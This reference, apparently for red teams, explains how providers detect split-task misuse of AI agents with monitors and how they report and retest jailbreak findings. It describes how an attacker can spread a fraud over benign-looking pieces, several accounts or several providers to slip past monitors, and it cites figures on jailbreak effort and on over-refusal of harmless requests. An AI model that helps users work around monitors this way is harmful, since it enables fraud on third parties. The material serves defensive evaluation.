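| The agent's actions | The searches it runs, the files it creates, the emails it sends | Harm in what the agent does, whoever asked for it | Work the criminal does himself with the results |

The last row differs from the others in the kind of material, not the amount. A monitor can judge an action alone or with everything that came before it as context. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors that judge the content of a conversation with monitors that judge the agent's latest action, and the choice mattered most for prompt injection. In their injection tests, every record contained a planted malicious instruction, but in the benign records the agent ignored it. A content monitor that read the whole conversation could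 barely distinguish the benign records from the malicious ones, while an action monitor with the same history separated them almost perfectly.

Monitors also differ in when they give a verdict. One that reads only users' messages can stop a request before the agent starts work, but its verdict can't reflect whether the agent refused.

### Detecting pieces and detecting users

Most studies of monitors report AUC, short for "area under the curve". The monitor gives each case a suspicion score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful cases score 9 and 5, and three benign cases score 6, 3 and 2. The harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor that guesses at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

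The AUC measures how well a monitor ranks cases. To act on the ranking, a provider has to choose a threshold above which the monitor flags a case. A lower threshold raises the recall (the share of harmful cases flagged) but also the false positive rate.

Brown and colleagues had built biology questions to measure uplift, and they also used them to test detection. Software split these questions, which guarded models refuse, into pieces. It did the same to questions from WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge, which the same models answer. A classifier then had to identify which set each piece came from. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces, little better than chance, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the prompts from each set, which gave it examples of exactly the attack it would face. Its AUC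 rose to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks.

This was a hard test because the "safe" pieces came from questions about dangerous biology. A provider's ordinary traffic is mostly recipes, code and homework, which should be much easier to tell apart from pieces of a weapons question. The test is still relevant to biologists and others whose work resembles the attack, because they are the honest users a monitor is most likely to flag.

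Brown and colleagues next tried to identify harmful users rather than harmful pieces. Their stateful monitor scores every request a user makes and keeps the 30 most suspicious in a buffer. With each new request, a model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is misusing the system. Keeping the most recent requests would be simpler, but the early pieces of a long campaign would drop out before the last one arrived.

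| Model making the judgement | AUC without the buffer | AUC with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained five times as much from the buffer, perhaps because it was better at working out how separate requests fit together. A provider that stores more history but uses a small classifier to read it may therefore see little benefit. Part of the gain may also come from the change of task, since a harmful user usually sends several suspicious requests, which give the monitor more chances to notice something than a single piece does.

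Even with the buffer, most flags were wrong. The researchers set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the misuse. When one in ten of a harmful user's requests was harmful, 18.7 percent of the flags were correct with the buffer, compared with 15.6 percent when the monitor judged requests separately. When one in 100 was harmful, the figures were 13.0 and 1.5 percent. The paper's table labels the share of flags that were wrong a "false positive rate", but the true false positive rate can be far lower.

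### The "surprisingly easy" result

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering agents, image generation and question answering, each with a version split into benign-looking pieces. The split tasks succeeded 87 percent of the time on average against GPT-4o. The researchers then added a monitor that rereads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives.

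A small model with a carefully written prompt stopped 93 percent of the attacks. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, while cutting costs by 90 percent and delay by half. Chen and colleagues conclude that guarding against these attacks is "surprisingly easy" with such monitors.

Low cost matters when a monitor rereads the whole conversation after each message. For a conversation of 72 messages of equal length, it reads the equivalent of 72 × 73 / 2 = 2,628 messages, about 36 times the length of the conversation. A provider could hardly afford this with its largest model. Pramod and colleagues found independent support for using small models. A version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 on split tasks when it read the whole conversation.

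The 93 percent figure depends on what counts as stopping an attack. According to Pramod and colleagues, DecomposedHarm credits the monitor for a flag at any point up to the piece that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged the criminal's first question about Tarnwick's suppliers would get full credit, although there would be no good reason to suspect him at that point. Only the false positive rate limits how often a monitor can earn credit for such guesses.

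### Asking when the flag comes

The Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also scores when a monitor raises a flag. It contains 6,219 records of an agent at work. Of these, 1,165 are split tasks from DecomposedHarm, about half harmful and half benign, typically with seven requests each. Another 582 mix honest requests with harmful ones. In 1,644 more, the agent starts a harmful task and then refuses to continue, and the remaining 2,828 cover prompt injection. One model, Gemma 4 26B, generated all the agent's messages and simulated the tools' replies, so no tools ran.

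Each harmful record has a harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent makes the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In the phishing case at the start of this reference, the window opens at message 25, where the agent commits to sending the email, and closes at message 68, where it mails out the stolen data. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. For split tasks, the window typically covers about 10 messages.

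The researchers tested 14 prompted monitors and three configurations of ready-made safety classifiers. The table shows how five of the prompted monitors, all using Gemma 4, performed on split tasks. The recall figures and the first column of timing figures use the most favourable threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below 10 percent. The last column uses a threshold the researchers set beforehand using separate benign records.

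| Monitor | AUC | Recall | First flag in the window, best threshold | First flag in the window, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges the overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
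| Picks out suspicious quotations, then scores those | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Uses a simple prompt from Chen and colleagues | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 2.6% |

The monitor with the highest AUC and recall had some of the worst timing. Almost all the badly timed flags were early, and at most 3 percent of harmful records were flagged late. The last column is a better guide to deployment, because a provider has to choose its threshold before it sees the attacks. A red team should also set the threshold in advance, using benign traffic that it leaves out of the final test.

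Poor timing is less serious than it sounds. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's passwords, which their definition leaves outside the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and only one had no reasonable basis. The monitor that judges overall intent also scores users' messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share of well-timed flags rose from 16.6 to 41.0 percent.

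An early flag on a real attack may also not be a mistake. If the monitor stops the Tarnwick criminal while he is still asking for a letter, no money leaves the company, and the false positive rate already includes the honest users it stops. But if a person has to review the flag and sees only the supplier research and a draft letter, they may reasonably clear the account, and the theft then goes ahead. A team can test this by giving reviewers the record exactly as it stood at the first flag and asking what they would do.

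The labels are uncertain too. A language model labeled the message where each split-task window opens. A second model checked 40 records and picked exactly the same message in 67.5 percent of them, so small differences between monitors' timing scores mean little.

Before scoring the records in which the agent refuses, the team should decide whether the monitor's job is to block actions or to find dangerous accounts. The monitor that judges overall intent gave most refusals a suspicion score above 8 out of 10, because a message declining to help with fraud confirms that the conversation is about fraud. Monitors that judge actions ignored the refusal, but with most models they had already flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations, although the agent had done nothing harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent never carried out the harm. That makes sense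 for a monitor that blocks actions, but a refused request may be the best evidence available to one that looks for dangerous accounts, since attackers in the misuse records often reworded their requests and tried again.

### How the results fit together

Brown et al., Chen et al. and Pramod et al. tested their monitors on different problems, which may be why their findings seem to conflict on how hard split tasks are to detect.

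The two studies differ in how well the pieces hide the plan. In the Oxford benchmark, even a monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, so many of the individual steps must have looked suspicious. The agent took some concretely harmful action in about 91 percent of the harmful split tasks. Brown and colleagues' pieces were questions about biology, and the harm came from combining the answers. Brown and colleagues also used different honest cases, comparing their attacks with other questions about hazardous biology.

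Another difference is the span of the attack. The monitors in the Oxford benchmark read a single conversation that contained every piece, and the monitor Chen and colleagues propose also accumulates requests as they arrive. Only Brown and colleagues tested whether a monitor could connect a user's requests across sessions, and they used simulated users whose requests they drew at random.

It seems easy to notice, at some point in a single conversation, that an agent is helping with something harmful, if the steps give some sign of it and the provider can tolerate a 10 percent false positive rate. The simple prompt from Chen and colleagues caught 94.4 percent of the attacks in the Oxford benchmark, close to the 93 percent they reported. That result doesn't extend to a week of separate, well-disguised requests. To test that case, a team could run tasks like those in DecompBench in separate sessions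 and give the monitor the account's whole history.

Attackers who adapt to a monitor can also weaken it. Brown and colleagues found this with their monitor, but Chen and colleagues report that theirs held up against the adaptive attacks they tried.

A team can avoid rerunning the attacks for each comparison by recording them once and replaying them to each monitor. If it stores the score for every message, it can later try other thresholds without rerunning the monitors. It should also count the distinct scores each monitor produces, because a low count can reveal a software fault that might otherwise be mistaken for poor judgement by the monitor. Pramod and colleagues found that one model, on its default settings, used up its word limit on reasoning before it gave a score, and the software recorded the lowest score each time. The AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of distinct scores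 fell from 303 to 10.

### Could a better judge of single subtasks be enough?

In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper from an AAAI symposium, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that classifiers that read one piece at a time can't become good enough to spare providers from storing users' history. They studied company systems in which a main agent divides a request among several others. In one scenario, a user asks for live customer figures that board members can read on their own devices. The main agent plans to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the required approval.

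Of 14 such requests, 10 produced plans that broke company policy. The two classifiers the system used as checks flagged none of the 42 steps. According to the abstract, every step passed six families of classifiers, but in the paper's results one of them, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42. WildGuard was still little help, because it also flagged 7 of 24 steps in legitimate plans.

The proof starts from a "fragmentation score" for a plan P with steps T₁, T₂ and T₃:

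FS(P) = 1 − max f(Tᵢ)

Here f(Tᵢ) is the highest harm score that any classifier gives step i, and the formula takes the highest of these across the steps. If the classifiers block anything that scores τ or more, the plan gets past them exactly when FS(P) > 1 − τ. This only restates that a plan passes when every step scores below the threshold. A better classifier would score the steps differently and might block the same plan. The paper's second theorem, that no upgrade can close the gap, assumes that every step is safe and only the whole plan is unsafe, which is the point in dispute.

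The paper's evidence also counts against the strong claim. When Ahad and colleagues had a language model reason through the plans, it found a violation in a single step in all 14 cases. They conclude that the gap lies between classifiers that react to surface wording and models that reason about meaning. If so, a better judge of single steps could close some of the gap. How much is unclear, because the paper doesn't report how often the model found violations in legitimate plans, and the same model was too strict in another part of the study.

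When a malicious user and an honest user send the same request, a classifier that reads only that request has an AUC of 0.5, however good the underlying model is. In practice, the pieces of a split harmful task don't always match honest requests. The trained classifier in the biology test reached an AUC of 0.76 on single pieces, so the two sets must have differed. Better classifiers of single requests can therefore catch careless splitting.

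Ahad and colleagues propose checking the whole plan before any agent starts work. This is sensible, because the main agent's plan contains all the steps that the other agents receive separately. Their evidence for the checker is weaker than it looks. It caught all 10 attacks, but a request counted as an attack only if the checker had called its plan unsafe, so it could not have missed one. It also raised no false alarms on eight legitimate plans, but a checker with a true false positive rate of 31 percent would do the same about 5 percent of the time. The evidence is better for a set of fixed rules that track where data goes, because the definition of an attack didn't depend on those rules. They caught nine of the 10 attacks and flagged none of the legitimate plans.

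### Rare misuse and false alarms

Benchmarks contain at least roughly as many harmful cases as benign ones, but a provider's traffic is mostly benign. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to people misusing the model, and its monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, which is better than most monitors in these studies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
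|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about one in 112. Banning every flagged account would remove nearly 10,000 honest users to stop 90 criminals. At the 10 percent false positive rate in the Oxford tests, the monitor would flag 99,990 honest users.

The monitor is still useful as a first filter. It reduces a million accounts to about 10,000, and an account in that group is about 90 times more likely to belong to a misuser than one picked at random from the million. At ten minutes per account, a reviewer would need about 1,700 hours to check the group. A second automated check with the same recall and false positive rate, and with errors independent of the monitor's, would leave 81 misusers and about 100 honest users. But a second model that reads the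 same text will probably make many of the same mistakes, so a different kind of evidence, such as a link to a payment card from an earlier fraud, is likely to help more.

For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be 90 / 999,900, or about 0.009 percent. The monitors in these studies have much higher false positive rates. Pramod and colleagues tried a 2 percent limit on the false positive rate for Gemma's three main monitors, on both split tasks and prompt injection. In five of the six combinations, no usable threshold met the limit, because the monitor gave its highest score to too many benign records. This can happen even when a monitor's AUC is above 0.95, so a report needs to give the recall at a false positive rate that the provider could accept.

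Measuring such a low rate also takes far more benign traffic than most test sets contain. The Oxford results for split tasks used 525 benign records, so one false flag is a false positive rate of 0.19 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.009 percent, a team would need about 33,000 benign accounts with no false flags. A red team can't write that many realistic histories by hand, but it can test recall on its own attacks while the provider measures false positives on a sample of real traffic and reviewers check the flags for real misuse.

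The report must also specify the unit of the false positive rate, such as conversations or users. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of conversations and an honest user has 50 conversations in a month, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because some people, such as fraud investigators and security testers, do work that looks suspicious every time, so they would be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

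### Several accounts, several providers and privacy

An account's history helps only if the attacker sticks to one account. The Tarnwick criminal could ask for the letter from one account and the invoice from another. Brown and colleagues accept that this could defeat their monitor, but they argue that the attacker would have to open each account and find new payment details, and that frequent switching may attract attention. They suggest that providers could make switching harder with stronger identity checks, and point out that Anthropic banned accounts involved in the GTG-1002 campaign.

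This argument is weaker for attackers who use stolen credentials, as the French-speaking activist did, because the honest customer's traffic dilutes the evidence and a ban would fall on that customer. A red team can measure the effect by splitting one recorded campaign across one, two and four simulated accounts, some of which also contain ordinary traffic. It should run the monitor with and without the signals the provider uses to link accounts. If recall drops sharply with two accounts and recovers when the monitor has those signals, improving them would help more than improving the model that reads the requests.

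Linking accounts at one company doesn't help when the attacker uses several companies. Each provider then sees only part of the plan, and none sees the steps that the attacker does himself or gives to a model on his own computer, as in Jones and colleagues' combined attacks. Providers could share information about suspected misuse, but a customer whom one company flags by mistake might then lose access everywhere. A red team working for one provider can at least test how much that provider's monitor detects when it receives only half of the pieces.

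When a monitor can see more, a company reads and keeps more of what its customers write. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and warn that high AUCs are not evidence that these systems are ready to control real traffic. Brown and colleagues' buffer needs to keep only 30 requests per user rather than a full history, but it selects the most suspicious ones. For an honest person, these may be questions about an illness, a crime they suffered or a drug they are afraid to ask a doctor about.

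Some business customers also have agreements that stop the provider from keeping their data, so a monitor that depends on stored history can't protect those accounts. For other accounts, the provider has to decide how long to keep requests. A red team can inform that decision by replaying its recorded campaigns against the monitor with a day, a week and a month of history. If the monitor catches no more with a month of history than with a week, the provider has no security reason to keep the other three weeks.

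## Scoring, reporting and retesting

By the end of testing, a red team has records of refusals, completed subtasks, monitor flags and false alarms. Whoever decides whether to release the system needs to know what these results together show about a whole campaign.

### From findings to a judgement

Suppose a team runs the Tarnwick fraud 40 times against the complete product, spreading the pieces over a simulated week. The figures are invented.

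| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent refused a piece and the attacker found no way round it | 6 |
| The agent made an error that spoiled the fraud | 10 |
| The monitor stopped the account before the letter and invoice were ready | 10 |
| The monitor stopped the account after they were ready but before the agent sent them | 5 |
| The false bank details reached the accounts office | 9 |

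The attack success rate is 9 in 40, or 22.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 38 percent. This rate leaves out five more runs in which the criminal already had a finished letter and invoice that he could send from his own mailbox. Counting those, he got what he needed in 14 runs, or 35 percent. It also doesn't show that he would succeed in up to 24 of the 40 runs if the next model avoids the ten errors and nothing else catches those runs.

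Teams also have to decide which failures are most serious, but developers have no agreed scale for this, as Anthropic noted when it proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-step rating. Assessors first check how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak allows, and then how much of its ability the model retains, since some attacks get the model to comply but make its output worse.

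For a split task, assessors should apply the first step to the whole sequence, because each reply may be permissible on its own.

### Three measures of attack effort

Success per attempt is the share of individual tries that work. It is cheap to measure and useful for comparing two versions of a system, but it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

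1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The attacker's chances pass 50 percent at the 35th attempt.

Success within a budget is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker achieves at least once with a fixed number of attempts, hours or dollars. A team has to measure this directly rather than calculate it from the success rate per attempt, because real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack always works on 2 percent of tasks and never works on the others, its success rate is 2 percent both per attempt and within 50 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 50 attempts would be 64 percent. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests of Astra, which use a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

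Expert effort is the time a skilled tester needs to find the first universal jailbreak. The other two measures can leave out this search time if the tester starts with a ready-made attack. However, expert effort covers only the discovery. If someone spends seven hours finding an attack and shares it with 1,000 people, that works out to about 25 seconds of expert work per user.

### What UK AISI found

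UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the best-known figures on expert effort. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked. The jailbreaks reliably extracted prohibited information, and the answers were close in accuracy to those of a similar model without safeguards.

The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as an improvement from minutes to several hours "between model generations". But UK AISI doesn't name the systems or describe the second as the successor of the first. Davies, who leads its red team, said the latest models from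 different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to defeat. Part of the 40-fold difference could therefore come from the choice of systems.

Search times also vary by luck. If two systems were equally hard to break and each search had the same chance of succeeding at every moment, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other about 5 percent of the time (2 in 43). Luck is probably not the main explanation here, because the tester broke the first system with a publicly known attack and had to invent a new one for the second. The ten minutes therefore measured how long it took to find and apply an existing attack. Once a developer blocks a public attack, the measured effort can jump from minutes to hours even if the rest of the system is no stronger.

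AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no second edition, so newer figures come from tests of individual models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for that model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. Davies had earlier reported a time of about ten minutes for requests outside biology on another model. The longer time suggests that at least one developer has strengthened its cyber safeguards, but two tests of different models don't establish a trend.

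The number of attacks made in an hour of expert time can also vary widely. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers who, after a refusal, used software to send the model thousands of questions and prompts until it complied. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As software does more of the searching for jailbreaks, expert hours may fall even though the safeguards have not changed. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and the computing power used as well as the hours.

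Developers publish some figures on computing power, but they are hard to compare. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. For Astra, it estimates 200,000 GPU-hours, but that figure covers only one part of the search and counts only the tested model's own computation. The smaller figure doesn't mean OpenAI tested Astra less, and neither figure measures how much computation a successful attack takes.

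### What rising effort means

Many people with little skill or patience can't carry out an attack that takes hours instead of minutes, and UK AISI expects that novices would need far longer than its experts. A long search also gives a provider more chances to notice the attacker. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay dangerous capabilities from becoming cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare.

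The effort an attack takes doesn't measure how much harm it would do if it succeeded. UK AISI warns that its measure of compliance doesn't cover whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. The measured effort also applies only to the kind of request the testers tried. UK AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even within a category the developer had tried to protect.

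Customers cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes most of the progress in resistance to developers' work on defences.

Expert effort may also be irrelevant to a split task, because the model may never refuse any of the pieces. A developer could increase the time needed to find a universal jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours without adding to the Tarnwick criminal's work. For split tasks, a team should instead record how long it takes to divide the whole campaign into pieces that the model will complete, including the time spent on failed versions.

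### What a report must state

| A report should state | Otherwise a reader can't tell |
|---|---|
| The versions of the model and each safeguard | Whether the results apply to the product on sale |
| What access the testers had | Whether an outsider could have found the same attack |
| The budget in attempts, hours and computing power | Whether a failed attack reflects a strong system or a short search |
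| Who split the tasks, or wrote the roles and false claims | Whether a more skilled attacker would do better |
| The controls, such as whole tasks, neutral roles and matching honest requests | Whether the method under test caused the result |
| The scoring method, including what counts as a completed campaign | What a "success" is |
| How often the judges agreed with one another and with people | How many successes might be grading errors |
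| Failures by cause | Whether a safeguard worked or the agent made a mistake |
| The false positive rate and its unit | What the protection costs honest users |

The report should also explain how the team chose the attacks it tested. In November 2026, AISI published a case study of how this choice can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading. If a team picks attacks that the monitor already catches, a high detection rate is little evidence that the monitor will catch other attacks.

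### System cards from 2026

Developers publish much of their testing in system cards. The next table compares what OpenAI reported about jailbreaks and cyber safeguards for two models released just over four months apart.

| Item | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Version | UK AISI attacked a version that OpenAI later changed; OpenAI checked other testers' attacks on the final one | Jailbreak benchmarks used the model alone; red-teaming included its safeguards |
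| Access | Not stated | Internal testers saw the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies; outside firms saw which stages blocked them |
| Budget | Six expert hours for UK AISI; not stated for other testers | 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated search; no hours for outside firms |
| Honest requests | Included in OpenAI's refusal tests | Included, with completion rates for defensive cyber work |
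| Scoring | Whether the model gave prohibited help | Prohibited help, and whether the model could still build working exploits |
| Judge agreement | Not stated | Not stated |
| Failures by cause | Separates model and classifier failures for biology but not for cyber | No breakdown by safeguard |
| Split tasks and false identities | No separate results | Part of the threat model, but no separate results |

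Both cards rely mainly on openly harmful requests. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 with malicious cyber queries that OpenAI supplied, partly in multi-turn tasks with an agent. Using several turns makes a test more realistic but doesn't necessarily hide the user's aim.

OpenAI's threat model for Astra is much closer to the campaigns in the misuse records. It covers users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products, and attackers who take over a trusted customer's account. A stolen account could be very valuable, because Daybreak Blue access raises Astra's completion rate for exploits that prove a flaw is real from 2.4 to 92 percent. OpenAI's description of the safeguards includes no success rate for an impostor using such an account, or for a campaign split across several.

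The closest test in the card concerns self-harm and violence, and uses conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also ran these conversations with a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations, and reports significant gains for Astra on every set. The results suggest that Astra can recognise some hidden purposes, but a person in distress usually leaves different clues from a fraudster posing as an office clerk.

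Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes multi-turn safeguard tests, which the company updates as attackers change their methods. Overall, Sonnet 5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4.6. The card reports four cyber evaluations in more detail, but these measure hacking skill rather than the ability to notice that a series of ordinary requests forms an attack. A good score on a multi-turn test may not carry over to split tasks if the test states the harmful aim openly at some point, so readers of any card should check whether it does.

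Only a test of the whole attack chain can show how much protection several layers of defence add. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards would still prevent the harm if an attacker completed one of them. This is persuasive if the safeguards fail independently. If they have a 30 percent chance of stopping an attack at each of six steps, the chance of completing all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. But a universal jailbreak that works at the first step will probably work at the others too, and a task split into innocuous pieces may not trigger any of the safeguards.

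### From a private report to a retest

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak is one of the better-documented cases of testers reporting a finding to a developer. The attack drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reports that the institute could not check the fix.

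OpenAI says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. But it describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's work, so the statement doesn't establish that the fix stopped this attack. OpenAI responded to the finding, but it isn't clear whether an independent tester confirmed the fix.

OpenAI said that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. In September it reported that earlier cyber jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying exploits when its testers tried them on Astra. It didn't say whether UK AISI's attack was among them. Even if it was, Astra is a different model with additional safeguards, so the result can't show whether the April fix worked on GPT-5.5.

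The original report has to let the developer reproduce the failure so that it can be retested. OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit complete records of their attacks, which are especially important for a split task. If a tester reports only that the agent wrote a letter about new bank details, the developer will reasonably close the case as normal behaviour. The report needs every piece in order, the account and session each came from, any claims the user made, and the resulting state of the environment. The tester should send the report privately and agree with the developer on what to publish and when.

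### Why a retest needs new cases

Rerunning the reported attack checks whether the developer has blocked it, but this is the easiest test to pass. A developer can train a classifier on the exact prompts in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. In the Tarnwick fraud, for example, a filter might block letters about bank details but still let the criminal get the same result with a revised invoice.

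When OpenAI tested Astra, neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. Searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. A retest that used only the old attacks and variations on them would have missed these failures.

Old attacks also make comparisons between models unfair. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the attacking software had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data, which makes Astra's score more convincing. Attacks designed to defeat Astra might still succeed more often.

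A retest also needs enough attempts. If an attack works 2 percent of the time, 50 independent attempts will all fail in about 36 percent of retests, even if nobody has changed the system. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the team needs at least 149 attempts.

A retest must also include honest users, because the simplest way to stop an attack is to refuse more requests. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many people make each kind of request and how much harm the extra refusals prevent.

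For the Tarnwick fraud, the team could have someone who hasn't seen the fix write new pieces for the same plan. It could also change the order of the pieces and the number of accounts, and test another fraud with a similar structure. The team should withhold some of these cases from the developer so it can reuse them after the next fix.

### Legal requirements

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, published in 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to building safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and to reporting their evaluations to the EU's AI Office. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

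Under the code, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A campaign like GTG-1002 clearly involves cyber offence, whether or not the attacker splits the work. Ordinary invoice fraud probably falls outside all four risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires disclosure but not an independent audit. Large developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion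 in damage. A developer could therefore comply without testing whether its office agent would help someone steal a payment from a company like Tarnwick.
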